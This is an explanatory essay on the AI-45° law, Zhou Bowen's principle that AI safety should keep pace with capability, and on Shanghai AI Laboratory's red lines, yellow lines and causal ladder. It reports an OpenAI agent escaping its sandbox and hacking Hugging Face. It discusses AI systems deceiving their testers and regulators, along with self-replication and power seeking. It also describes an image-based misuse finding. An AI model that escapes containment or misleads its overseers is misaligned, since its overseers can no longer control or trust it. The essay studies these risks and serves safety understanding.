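# The AI-45° law: the principle that AI safety and capability should advance together

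## Shanghai AI Laboratory and the gap between AI capability and AI safety

The AI-45° law is the principle that the safety and capability of AI systems should rise together over the long run. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, proposed it in July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The name refers to a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, where the two trace a 45-degree line if they stay equal. The Chinese name, AI-45°平衡律, translates literally as a law of balance. Zhou presented the law as a rule to follow, not a description of how AI develops by itself, and he complained that safety had fallen well behind capability.

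### Capability, safety and *anquan*

Capability is how well an AI system performs tasks. For example, a tenant relies on a chatbot's capability when they paste in a forty-page lease and ask who pays for a broken boiler. Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and report a score such as the share of tasks a model gets right.

Safety is how reliably a system avoids harm. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students at Shanghai AI Laboratory red-teaming chatbots, or deliberately attacking them to find where they fail. One question was whether a woman in her third month of pregnancy can take cetirizine, a common allergy tablet. A safe system gives her an answer that will not hurt her, or sends her to a doctor. Another question was about the geography of the nonexistent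 "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa. This could also count as a test of capability, which overlaps with safety here, since a model that describes the desert as real is making a factual error.

People in the field also use "safety" to mean the training methods, tests and controls that make a system behave well. Safety in this sense can improve without making a particular system safer, because its developer may not use the new techniques.

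A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose performance is at or near the best of its time. Most worries about severe harm concern frontier models, because they gain new abilities first, before anyone has seen what people will do with those abilities.

Chinese sources are also hard to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and a translator has to pick one. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 review of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, cites the China scholar Matt Sheehan on why the choice matters. Sheehan writes that when the Chinese Communist Party has called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, it has historically meant mainly national security and sovereign control over the technology, and only secondarily whether the systems themselves behave safely.

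Individual tests have the same ambiguity. FlagEval, a Beijing evaluation platform, has a category for safety and values that checks both whether a model will help with a cyberattack and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP". Any Western safety institute would consider only the first check part of its work, but a good score in the category could reflect either one.

Official usage may be shifting. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a major party meeting, called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows the field, points out in *AI Safety in China* (2025) that the official English version used "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had "security". But English-language Chinese media still use "AI security" in headlines about humans losing control of AI. *Anquan* is also the word used in the state's formula about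 balancing development and security, so a Chinese reader can recognise that formula in Zhou's principle where an English reader would not.

### Why safety lags

The gap exists partly because developers add most safeguards after a model has gained most of its abilities. They first train the model on an enormous quantity of text and other data, which gives it both wanted and unwanted abilities. They then train it further on examples of good conduct, add filters that screen questions and answers, and limit what the running system can reach. Each new model therefore has abilities that its safeguards were not designed for.

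Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, told a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference that adding safety afterwards through patches and guardrails has stopped working. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (Long and Wang, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes his reasoning that a model that can reason, plan and use tools can also find blind spots in its protections and deceive strategically. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) divided safety work into three levels of depth. Laws and punishments make people afraid to do harm with AI. Mathematical and algorithmic constraints would make an AI system unable to do harm, and aligning its values would leave it with no wish to. Xiong said that most present effort goes into laws and punishments and that the other two are a very long way off.

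Shanghai AI Laboratory organised that forum, and the speakers' emphasis on built-in safety matches its own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Stronger support for their view came from outside China the same month, when an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which OpenAI was testing the agent, was the sort of external safeguard Gao had in mind.

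Underfunding is the other common explanation for the gap. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), the investor Zhang Hongjiang, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, calls global investment in keeping AI under control far from adequate. He compares AI with nuclear power, where he says most research funding for power plants now goes to safety, to prevent another Chernobyl. He gives no figure for AI.

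Any ratio of capability spending to safety spending depends heavily on what one counts as each, so a precise figure is suspect unless it comes with definitions. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and also less likely to do damage, and a company could record the cost under either category. Staff and computing power are also hard to classify, since a test of how well a model hacks measures both its safety and its capability. It seems safe to say that capability gets a much larger share of money, staff and computing power than safety does.

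Counts of published research are firmer, but they cover only safety, not capability. According to Concordia AI, Chinese institutions published about 18 papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2024, up from roughly seven in 2023. The number of Chinese research groups with a sustained record in the subject rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024, though a group qualified if one of its researchers had anchored three such papers, which is not a high bar. The growth is real, but it started from a small base. The monthly rate stayed flat through 2024, which might mean that the surge of interest after ChatGPT had levelled off.

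Slow feedback may be another cause of the gap, and more money would not quickly fix it. At the 2026 forum Zhou said that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5% to 88% in a year, while the best models completed only 3% of end-to-end scientific discovery tasks, a figure that had barely moved in 18 months. He attributed the difference to feedback. A computer can check a program in seconds, whereas an experiment can take months and usually fails. Zhou was talking about science, but much of safety seems to have the same problem. A safeguard can pass every test its developer thought of and then fail months after release, when somebody tries something new.

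Safety frameworks and red lines come up often in efforts to close the gap. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A red line is a threshold of intolerable outcomes that an AI system must not cross. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists, agreed on five red lines: AI systems must not copy themselves autonomously, seek power, assist weapons development, carry out cyberattacks or deceive.

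### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the laboratory at the World AI Conference in July 2020. Companies and investors signed deals worth more than 30 billion yuan at the same ceremony, China Daily (2020) reported. The laboratory's stated purpose is to support China's AI industry and to be a source of original AI theory and technology. Its first director was Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime, who died in late 2023.

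The city of Shanghai funds the laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found it unclear whether the national government does too, since only unofficial sources described it as a national laboratory. The Chinese journalists Fan and Jiang (2026) have since called it a national-level strategic scientific force in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, an interview for the news site The Paper. *Profile*, by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, classes it among the "New R&D Institutes" and says that such state-backed laboratories lead advanced AI development in China, as big technology companies do in the United States. That claim now looks too strong, because Kimi K3, which Chen and Gu (2026) describe in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* as the world's largest open-source model, comes from a private start-up, Moonshot AI.

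Still, the laboratory builds serious models, which it releases openly under the name Intern. Shanghai AI Lab's *Intern Large Models* page lists families that handle text, images and scientific data. In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a science model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. According to Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), the model contains 512 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and uses eight of them for a given problem, so only about 22 billion parameters are active at a time. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that the model beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on several scientific benchmarks and matched or exceeded strong open models on general tasks. Newer systems have since replaced both of those rivals, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026)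 presents a newer model from the laboratory, with 397 billion parameters, for carrying out research over many steps.

The laboratory is therefore a developer with a direct interest in capability. The October 2024 review said that safety was not the laboratory's stated focus, but named it one of the most promising Chinese partners for foreign safety institutes because of its researchers' publications. One of their benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench, showed that models that accept pictures are easier to misuse when the picture matches the request. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb is more likely to answer when the user attaches a photograph of one. Another, SALAD-Bench, tests among other things whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform that ranks models on existing benchmarks. Most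 of these measure capability, and in October 2024 six measured safety.

The laboratory's capability work and safety work overlap awkwardly in places. Intern-S1-Pro got top scores on tests of molecular and biological knowledge, and SALAD-Bench is meant to detect the misuse of that kind of knowledge.

Some of the laboratory's safety research is done at its Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the principle at length, lists the center as the affiliation of all four authors. A safety group at the laboratory has named itself AI45Lab after the principle, and Shanghai AI Lab's *AI45Research* page gives the group's mission as to "co-evolve" safety and capability. Its slogan is a move from "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI", meaning that developers build safety in from the start. In July 2024, the laboratory and the city government announced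 a separate venture, the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, but early the next year Concordia AI could find no news of any activity there.

Outside observers rate the laboratory's safety work highly by Chinese standards. Logogram's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is otherwise quite sceptical of the scientists it covers, but it places the laboratory among the most active in China on AI safety and credits it with much of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

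### Zhou Bowen and the World AI Conference

Zhou made his career working on AI capability. He earned his doctorate at the University of Colorado and worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017, finishing as chief scientist of the Watson Group. He then ran AI research and the cloud business at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, until 2021, when he founded the company Frontis.ai. Xu (2022) reported in *Former Head of JD.Com's AI Research Institute Becomes Professor at Tsinghua University* that the university, in Beijing, made him a tenured professor in 2022. His best-known papers concern how neural networks represent and summarise text.

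Bowen Zhou became director of the laboratory in April 2024, according to Tsinghua University's page on him, or in July, according to MERICS. Either way, he was new to the post when he proposed the 45° line, and fairly new to speaking publicly about safety. He also leads the team that builds the laboratory's Intern-S science models, so he is responsible for both the capability and the safety work he wants to balance.

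Zhou now also has a role outside the laboratory. TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026) reports that he chairs a working group, founded in March 2026, at TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The group gives him a central part in deciding how to measure the risks of frontier models. He told the magazine that safety is "not a brake on AI innovation". In The Paper's interview, he said that people used to think of development and safety as a tug-of-war, but that he prefers to think of climbing a mountain, where every step up needs firm ground under it. He said a climber should not ignore danger to reach the summit, nor stand still for the sake of safety.

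He first proposed the principle at the World AI Conference, which Shanghai has hosted annually since 2018 with support from central government ministries. The event is as much a trade fair as a conference. According to Fudan University, humanoid robots boxed and start-ups pitched to investors there in 2025. It is also a political occasion. In 2024 the organisers added a high-level meeting on global AI governance, with a ministerial roundtable of more than 30 countries, and in 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the opening ceremony. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance out of 107 in 2024, up from ten out of 133 the year before.

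## The July 2024 speech that proposed the 45° line

Zhou proposed the 45° line in a keynote speech on 4 July 2024, the opening day of that year's World AI Conference. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024) reported it the same day in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both 'clever' and trustworthy"), an article for the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News*.

### What Zhou said

Zhou began by listing people's worries about AI in order of public attention: data leaks, privacy and copyright, then forgery and disinformation, then bias, then the effect on jobs. He introduced loss of human control through science-fiction films. Early signs of these risks had appeared, he said, but most were still potential. Zhou also reminded the audience of a May 2023 open letter in which hundreds of AI scientists and public figures had ranked AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Two days later, the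 Xinhua article *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (Zhou Zhou, You Zhixin and colleagues, 2024) quoted part of his list of worries in English but left out the 45° line.

He spoke more plainly about loss of control the next day, in his closing remarks at a forum on frontier AI safety that Concordia AI hosted at the conference. According to Concordia AI (2024), he listed it with malicious use and systemic harm to society as risks that increase as the technology approaches "SuperAI".

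In the keynote, Zhou said the root cause of all these worries is that AI is developing out of balance. He showed a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. He described capability as growing exponentially. On the safety axis, he listed red-teaming, safety labels, guardrails that stop a model from giving certain answers, and evaluations. He called this work scattered and fragmented, and said developers add it after the fact. He described such development as "lame" (跛脚), like a person walking with one bad leg.

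As Gao and colleagues describe the chart, its capability axis has a growth curve, while its safety axis has a list of techniques and a complaint about how researchers organise them. A list of techniques gives no value to plot, so although the chart could illustrate a gap, it is hard to see how anyone could have measured the gap from it.

Zhou blamed the imbalance on a huge difference in investment between safety and capability. He compared the two on how systematic the research is, how much talent it attracts, how strong the commercial drive is, and how much computing power it gets. Some of these are investments only in a loose sense. A company can choose to move staff and computing power to safety, but commercial drive is harder to change because customers pay for what a model can do, and a bigger safety budget would not by itself alter that.

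China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quotes Zhou as saying that only 1 percent of investment goes to AI security or to putting safety first, and that the field should pursue trustworthiness instead of a larger market. The article does not explain what he counted as investment, or whose investment he meant, so the figure is best taken to mean "very little".

His remedy was a body of techniques that would put safety first and still let performance grow over the long run, and he called this the AI-45° law. Under the law, AI should develop roughly along the 45° line over the long run, though short-run departures are acceptable. Development must not stay below or above the line for long, and staying above it would hinder AI's development and its use in industry.

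Zhou attached four requirements: a strong technology drive, optimisation of the whole process, participation by many parties, and agile governance. Gao and colleagues list these without explaining them, and none would help a developer find out where its own system sits on the chart. A couple of them do look like answers to the complaints Zhou had just made. If safety work comes too late, optimising the whole process presumably means doing it at every stage, from the choice of training data to release. A strong technology drive probably means getting safety from better engineering more than from rules. Participation by many parties fits his earlier remark that preventing these risks would take efforts from all sides. Agile governance is a common phrase in Chinese AI policy for rules that officials revise as the technology changes. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University who spoke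 in the same session, also argued for it at Concordia AI's forum.

Zhou offered the causal ladder, his laboratory's three-layer ordering of safety techniques, as a technical route and acknowledged that others might also work.

### What kind of law it is

The AI-45° law is a principle about how AI safety and capability should advance. It differs from Moore's law, which began with Gordon Moore's observation in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and his prediction that this would continue. Zhou used his chart to show capability far ahead of safety, which would have refuted the AI-45° law if it were a claim of that kind. It also has no legal force, since no legislature passed it and developers face no fine for ignoring it.

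The AI-45° law is a recommendation. Zhou called it a system of technical thinking, and Yang and colleagues, including Zhou, called it a "guiding principle" in a December 2024 paper. Zhou's publications page at Tsinghua University describes it as a law "for balancing capability with safety". The Chinese word 律 is compatible with all these descriptions, since it appears in the words for a scientific law, a statute and self-discipline.

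The 45° line is a recommendation, so whether AI progress has followed it is not evidence for or against it. One can still ask whether following it would do any good, and whether a developer could tell that it was following it. The second question is harder to answer.

### The rule against staying above the line

Zhou proposed both a lower limit and an upper limit, which is the more unusual of the two. The lower limit alone would have been enough to say that safety should catch up.

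There is a sensible case for it, because excessive caution also harms people. A chatbot that refuses every medical question, including whether cetirizine is safe in pregnancy, will never give dangerous medical advice, but it also won't help a pregnant woman with a blocked nose find out that the tablet is harmless. If a hospital keeps a diagnostic system in trials for years after the trials have stopped turning up problems, some patients will be diagnosed later than they could have been. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody reports them as AI accidents.

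Zhou himself gave a somewhat different reason, which concerned development and industrial application. The English and Chinese versions differ on which limit this reason supports. In the Chinese report, the clause about hindering development comes straight after the words "above 45°" and most naturally explains only the upper limit. The lower limit then rests on the risks he listed at the start of the speech. Xinhua Silk Road's English version applies the reason to both limits, saying that the balance should not stay below or above 45° for long periods, "as this would hinder development and industrial application". On that wording, unsafe AI is a problem because it is bad for industry. The translator may simply have compressed the original, but someone who reads only the English could easily take the whole principle for an economic one.

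The upper limit is also hard to reconcile with Zhou's call for safety to come first. If safety has priority, too much of it should be a smaller fault than too little, yet the rule treats the two alike. Perhaps "first" refers to the order of work, so that developers design for safety from the beginning instead of adding it at the end. That would fit his complaint about late safeguards, but not so well his remark in China Daily about pursuing trustworthiness instead of market scale, which sounds as if he ranks one goal above the other.

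In 2024 the upper limit had little practical effect because, by Zhou's account, the field was far below the line. It would matter more to a developer that wanted to hold back capability for a long time while rivals kept advancing theirs.

### Equal levels, equal rates and matched investment

People who explain the 45° line tend to slide between three different ideas:

- **Equal levels:** a system's safety should be as high as its capability.
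- **Equal rates:** safety should improve as fast as capability does.
- **Matched investment:** money, staff and computing power for safety should keep pace with what goes into capability.

A system can improve in capability and safety at equal rates and still remain below the 45° line. Suppose someone scores both from 0 to 100, and a system starts at capability 60 and safety 20. If it gains 20 points on each over the next year, it reaches 80 and 40. It has moved at exactly 45° on the chart, so a developer who aims at equal rates has followed the principle, but the system is still 40 points below the line. Another year at the same pace brings it to 100 and 60, with the same 40-point gap.

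Now suppose the developer aims for equal levels and wants to reach the line by the time capability gets to 80. Safety has to rise by 60 points while capability rises by 20, a climb of about 72°. Any developer that starts out behind has to climb more steeply than 45° for a long stretch to reach equal levels. If "above 45°" refers to the angle of travel, as it would under equal rates, a developer that climbs this steeply for long enough breaches the upper limit and is overdoing safety, even though equal levels require it to catch up.

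The speech fits a call for equal levels of safety and capability better than a call for equal rates of progress. Zhou complained that safety had already fallen behind, and equal rates would preserve that gap. His word "lame" also supports equal levels, because a person with one leg shorter than the other would still limp if both legs grew by the same amount.

His colleagues have tended to describe the law as requiring equal rates of improvement. At Concordia AI's forum, Wang Yingchun, the deputy director of the laboratory's governance research centre, explained it as capability and safety measures advancing together at a ratio of roughly 1:1. Yang and colleagues, including Wang, write that the two should improve at the same rate. This is a weaker requirement than the one in the speech, and easier to meet for a developer whose models are already well below the line. The distinction probably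 did not seem important to people who mainly wanted progress on safety, and there is no sign that anyone at the laboratory meant to weaken the requirement.

One advantage of matching investment is that money can be counted, at least roughly. In closing remarks at the forum, Zhou called for balancing investment between capability and safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, suggested there that 10% of AI research and development should go to safety and security, and Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one-third. Either would be far more than the 1% that Zhou mentioned, but a literal 1:1 split would give safety half, which nobody in Concordia AI's account of the forum asked for.

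Levels and rates are also easy to confuse when measuring spending. If a company spends 99 million yuan on capability and 1 million on safety, then doubles both, its safety spending has grown at the same rate as its capability spending, but its share is still 1 percent. Spending is also a poor measure of results, so a company could meet any investment target and stay as far below the line as before. Ten times the budget might raise the invented system's safety score from 20 to 70, or only to 22 if the researchers have no good ideas to spend it on.

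### Why the angle depends on the units

The example above assumed that one point of safety is equivalent to one point of capability. The speech doesn't establish this, but the angle depends on it. The table shows the same year of progress, from 60 to 80 on capability and from 20 to 40 on safety, on four different pairs of axes.

| How the axes are drawn | Distance moved right | Distance moved up | Angle |
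|---|---|---|---|
| Both scored out of 100 | 20 | 20 | 45° |
| Safety scored out of 10 | 20 | 2 | about 6° |
| Capability scored out of 10 | 2 | 20 | about 84° |
| Both on a logarithmic scale | 0.29 | 0.69 | about 67° |

The system is the same in every row. It seems to neglect safety badly in the second row and to neglect capability in the third, but the only difference is whether one of the tests is scored out of 10 or out of 100.

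On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the year's progress looks steeper than 45° because safety doubled while capability grew by only a third. To follow a 45° line on this scale, safety would also have to grow by a third, from 20 to about 27, and the gap between capability and safety would widen from 40 points to 53. "The same rate" can therefore mean equal points or equal percentages, and if the percentages are equal, a system whose safety starts behind its capability falls further behind in points.

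The choice of scale could matter in practice, because Zhou described capability as exponential, and people often plot exponential growth on a logarithmic scale. Suppose capability doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, while safety rises by one point a year. If the horizontal axis counts doublings of capability, the system moves one step right and one step up each year, at 45°. On an ordinary scale, it moves eight steps right and one step up in the last year, at about 7°, so the same progress no longer looks balanced.

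It is also unclear what the capability axis should measure. At the 2026 forum, as Long and Wang reported, Zhou contrasted AI's progress in programming with its progress in science. If the axis measures programming, AI moved about 83 points to the right in a year, and safety would have had to rise by as much to match. If it measures scientific discovery, AI hardly moved, and safety would have needed little or no improvement. An average of the two would depend on how many tests of each kind it included.

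Zhou seems to think that capability needs more than one axis. On the same day as the keynote, he gave another talk on the route to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad abilities like a person's. Zheng (2024), in *WAIC 2024| 专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径*, reports that he described this route as having two dimensions, specialised skill and the ability to generalise across tasks. He wanted models that outdo 90% of human professionals at their specialities while staying broadly competent. The 45° line puts both dimensions on a single axis.

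Safety is at least as mixed. A model may refuse to help build a bomb and still describe the nonexistent Azkaban Desert as a real place. Its safety score could be 20 or 70, depending on how much weight the scorer gives each behavior.

Scoring safety in terms of capability could get round the problem of units. Zhou told Fan and Jiang in 2026 that AI might be like a tiger cub, which looks sweet when it is small and may turn on people when it grows up. A zoo can rate a fence by the jump it will contain, and because both are measured in metres, it makes sense to call a three-metre fence equal to a three-metre jump. Similarly, an AI system's safety score would be the highest level of capability that its safeguards can cope with. This would give the 45° line a meaning, but working out the score for a real model would be very hard, since it requires predicting how safeguards will hold up against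 abilities the model does not yet have.

It would also make the upper limit look odd. A zoo builds a tiger's fence higher than the tiger is known to jump, in case the measurement was too low, and keeps that margin for as long as it keeps the tiger. On this scale, it would likewise be sensible for a developer to stay above the line, which is where Zhou said nobody should stay for long. He could reply that a modest margin still counts as roughly on the line, and that he was objecting to a very large one. But then the rule would need some indication of how much margin is too much, and it has none.

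### The line as a direction

Zhou could fairly answer that all this takes the geometry too literally. He asked for development "roughly" along 45°, allowed for fluctuation, and gave no scale, which suggests he wasn't proposing a measurement. Wang's ratio was approximate too, and Yang and colleagues say that strict adherence to the line is not mandatory. By 2026 Zhou was explaining the same idea as a mountain climb, with no angle. On this view, the line illustrates a general direction for developers, who should stop treating safety as something to add later and raise it along with capability.

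This is a good reply, and it is probably enough for the situation Zhou described in 2024. When safety work is fragmented, late and underfunded, all three readings imply that much more of it is needed, whatever reasonable units are used. Similarly, a doctor can tell a patient with a poor diet to eat a more balanced one without first defining a unit of balance.

The reply works less well for the upper limit. A developer can follow the advice to do more safety work without measuring anything, but once it gets near the line, it needs a measurement to know which side it is on. A company that is keen to release a model can say that its safety work has caught up and that further delay would hinder industry. A regulator who disagrees can't check that claim against anything in the speech. The red and yellow lines that Yang and colleagues added five months later at least give the company and the regulator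 something more definite to argue about.

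## The December 2024 paper that added red and yellow lines

*Towards AI-45° Law* is a December 2024 position paper that reports no experiments. Yang and colleagues kept the 45° line and Zhou's complaint that safety lags behind capability. They added a red line and a yellow line to show when the lag becomes dangerous, and developed the causal ladder, which Zhou had described only briefly on stage.

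### "Crippled AI" and how strict the law is

The authors use "crippled AI" to mean AI whose capability has outrun its safety. The term is presumably their translation of the Chinese word for "lame" that Zhou used in July. The English can mislead, because programmers call software crippled when its maker has disabled some features, as in a trial version that won't save files. The authors worry about crippled AI because it may be able to do a great deal.

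The AI-45° law calls for safety and capability to improve at equal rates, but it doesn't require strict adherence to the line. So a developer could release a model with better reasoning a few months before its researchers knew how to test that reasoning properly, as long as the safety work then caught up.

Later papers that build on the law differ on how firm it is. *R²AI* (2025), which proposes that safety should adapt to new threats as an immune system does, states that capability and safety "must coevolve" along the diagonal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report on tests for severe risks, describes the law as an assumption that the two "should ideally be synchronized". A developer whose safety work is late has therefore broken a rule under the 2025 wording but only fallen short of an ideal under the 2026 wording.

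Flexibility needs a limit because otherwise a developer could stay below the 45° line for years and keep calling the lag temporary. The red and yellow lines limit how far safety may fall behind capability, no matter how long the lag lasts.

### The red line

Gao and colleagues do not mention danger zones in their report of the July speech. Zhou may already have had the idea, since newspaper reports omit details, but the December paper is the earliest source for it.

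The red line marks off a region to the lower right of the 45° line, where capability is high and safety is low. The paper places five dangers in this region, taken from the March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, the participants included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who the organisers say responded enthusiastically.

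The exact wording matters when plotting the dangers on a chart. The table paraphrases IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and adds the evidence needed to tell whether a system has crossed each line.

| Danger | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | The system's abilities |
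| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | The system's actions |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Mainly what people can do with its help |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | The system's abilities |
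| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other red lines | The system's abilities |

Words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave a lot to judgement. For example, a model that explains textbook chemistry helps a would-be weapon designer slightly, and somebody has to decide when such help becomes substantial. The signatories wanted developers to bear the burden of showing, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines.

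### The yellow line

The yellow line is an early warning that a system reaches before the red line. Models below it need only basic testing and evaluation, while more advanced models above it need stricter assurance. "Above" here means more capable, not higher on the chart, where height represents safety.

This idea also comes from the International Dialogues, which met in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may cross or come close to crossing a red line. Yang and colleagues cite the Venice statement and follow its wording closely.

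The Venice signatories argued that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model and can't guarantee that it is safe. They therefore wanted stricter assurance for models over the threshold, with developers submitting a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. The signatories also wanted monitoring to continue after release, partly because AI systems that interact with each other and with users may cause problems that nobody saw in the laboratory.

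Yang and colleagues present the yellow line as a complement to responsible scaling policies, which are safety frameworks like Anthropic's. That seems a fair description of the threshold itself. Their own contribution was mostly to put the threshold and the five dangers on the same chart as the 45° line, and combining them creates difficulties.

### Where the chart and the five dangers disagree

A zone drawn relative to the 45° line depends on the gap between a system's capability and its safety. The five dangers are things a system can do or does, and three of them depend on ability alone. A system can therefore be in the red zone under one definition and outside it under the other.

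Suppose a company builds an agent that can break into corporate networks without human help and scores 90 out of 100 for capability. The agent refuses every criminal request in testing, a second model monitors it, and only vetted security firms can use it. With these safeguards, it also scores 90 for safety. The agent is exactly on the 45° line, where it should be under the law. But it has also crossed the red line on cyberattacks, because the Beijing signatories said that no AI system should be *able* to carry out a seriously damaging attack by itself.

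The disagreement can also run in the other direction. A customer-service chatbot that gives out customers' addresses to anyone who asks might score 20 for capability and 5 for safety. That puts it below the 45° line, perhaps far enough to be in the red zone, but it is nowhere near being able to copy itself or help design a weapon.

The authors could reply that "able" should mean able with the safeguards in place. As long as the safeguards held, the network-breaking agent would not count as able to attack anyone, and the chart and the list would be consistent. This is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but much less convincing for an open model, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without the developer's vetting or second model. Shanghai AI Laboratory releases its Intern models openly, so what those models could do without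 safeguards matters a good deal.

Deception poses a different problem because it distorts the measurements. A system that misleads its testers gets a higher safety score than it deserves, so it appears closer to the 45° line than it is. A developer's chart could show every model well clear of the red zone even though one of them belongs inside it.

The yellow line has a similar problem. A threshold based only on capability, like the one in the IDAIS statement from Venice, would be a vertical line on the chart, so a developer could not get back across it by adding safeguards. If the yellow line instead slopes like the 45° line, adding enough safeguards would move a model back across it. The model would then need only basic testing even though it was as capable as before, and that testing might be too weak to show whether the new safeguards worked.

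Some of this trouble comes from using general capability as the horizontal axis. Logogram points out that METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had published a similar graph before Zhou's speech and may have influenced him. METR's graph had dangerous capabilities on the horizontal axis and protective measures on the vertical axis. It fits the five dangers better, because the leaky chatbot, with hardly any dangerous capabilities, would sit far to the left and the network-breaking agent far to the right. Still, a rule that bans an ability outright would be a vertical line on METR's graph too, because no amount of protection would satisfy it.

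Yang and colleagues give no numbers for either line, so it is unclear where the zones begin or how to measure the gap between safety and capability. The gap could be a fixed number of points, which puts the red line parallel to the 45° line, or a fixed proportion, which makes it a shallower line from the same corner of the chart. Suppose the network-breaking agent has weaker safeguards and scores 60 for safety, which puts it 30 points below the 45° line, while the chatbot is 15 points below. Only the agent is in the red zone if the red line is 20 points below the 45° line, but only the chatbot is if the red line falls where safety is half of capability. Most people would want the agent to count as more dangerous, which favours a fixed number of points, but Yang and colleagues don't specify which measure to use.

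*R²AI* includes a later version of the chart with some scores, plotting leading models by capability and safety, and reports a widening gap across the major laboratories. It also treats red and yellow as trajectories that AI development could follow over time, alongside the 45° one. A developer on a bad trajectory may still have years to change course. In the International Dialogues, by contrast, the signatories in Beijing used "red line" to mean a boundary that no system should cross even once.

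### The causal ladder

The red and yellow lines describe how much safety a system needs, and the causal ladder describes how to achieve it. Zhou named the ladder in honour of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) describes three levels of questions, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactuals.

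Questions about association concern which things tend to occur together. For example, customers who buy toothpaste may be more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes this as P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that someone observes *x*.

Questions about intervention concern what happens when somebody changes something. The shop's sales records are not enough to predict what doubling the price of toothpaste would do, because the price may have last doubled during a shortage, when customers were buying whatever they could find. Pearl writes the probability of *y* when someone deliberately sets *x* as P(*y* | do(*x*)). The shop could estimate it with an experiment, such as doubling the price in randomly chosen branches.

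Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Someone who took an aspirin and felt better may ask whether the headache would have gone away anyway. Pearl's notation is P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), the probability that *y* would have occurred under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ actually occurred. Even an experiment can't answer such a question directly, because nobody can go back and withhold the aspirin from the same person.

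The levels follow a logical order. Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but observations alone, however many, will not answer a question about an intervention.

Yang and colleagues turn this into three layers of safety techniques. The lowest is the approximate alignment layer, which corresponds to association. One of its techniques is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on sample requests paired with good answers. If the samples include many requests for help with burglary, each followed by a refusal, the model learns to associate such requests with refusals. It may still help a burglar who claims to be locked out of their own house, so the alignment is only approximate.

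The intervenable layer covers techniques for changing a system and observing the effect. In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers look for the internal parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. They might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever the model refuses a request, suppress it, and check whether the refusals stop. If they do, the pattern helps to cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them. This matches Pearl's distinction between association and intervention fairly closely.

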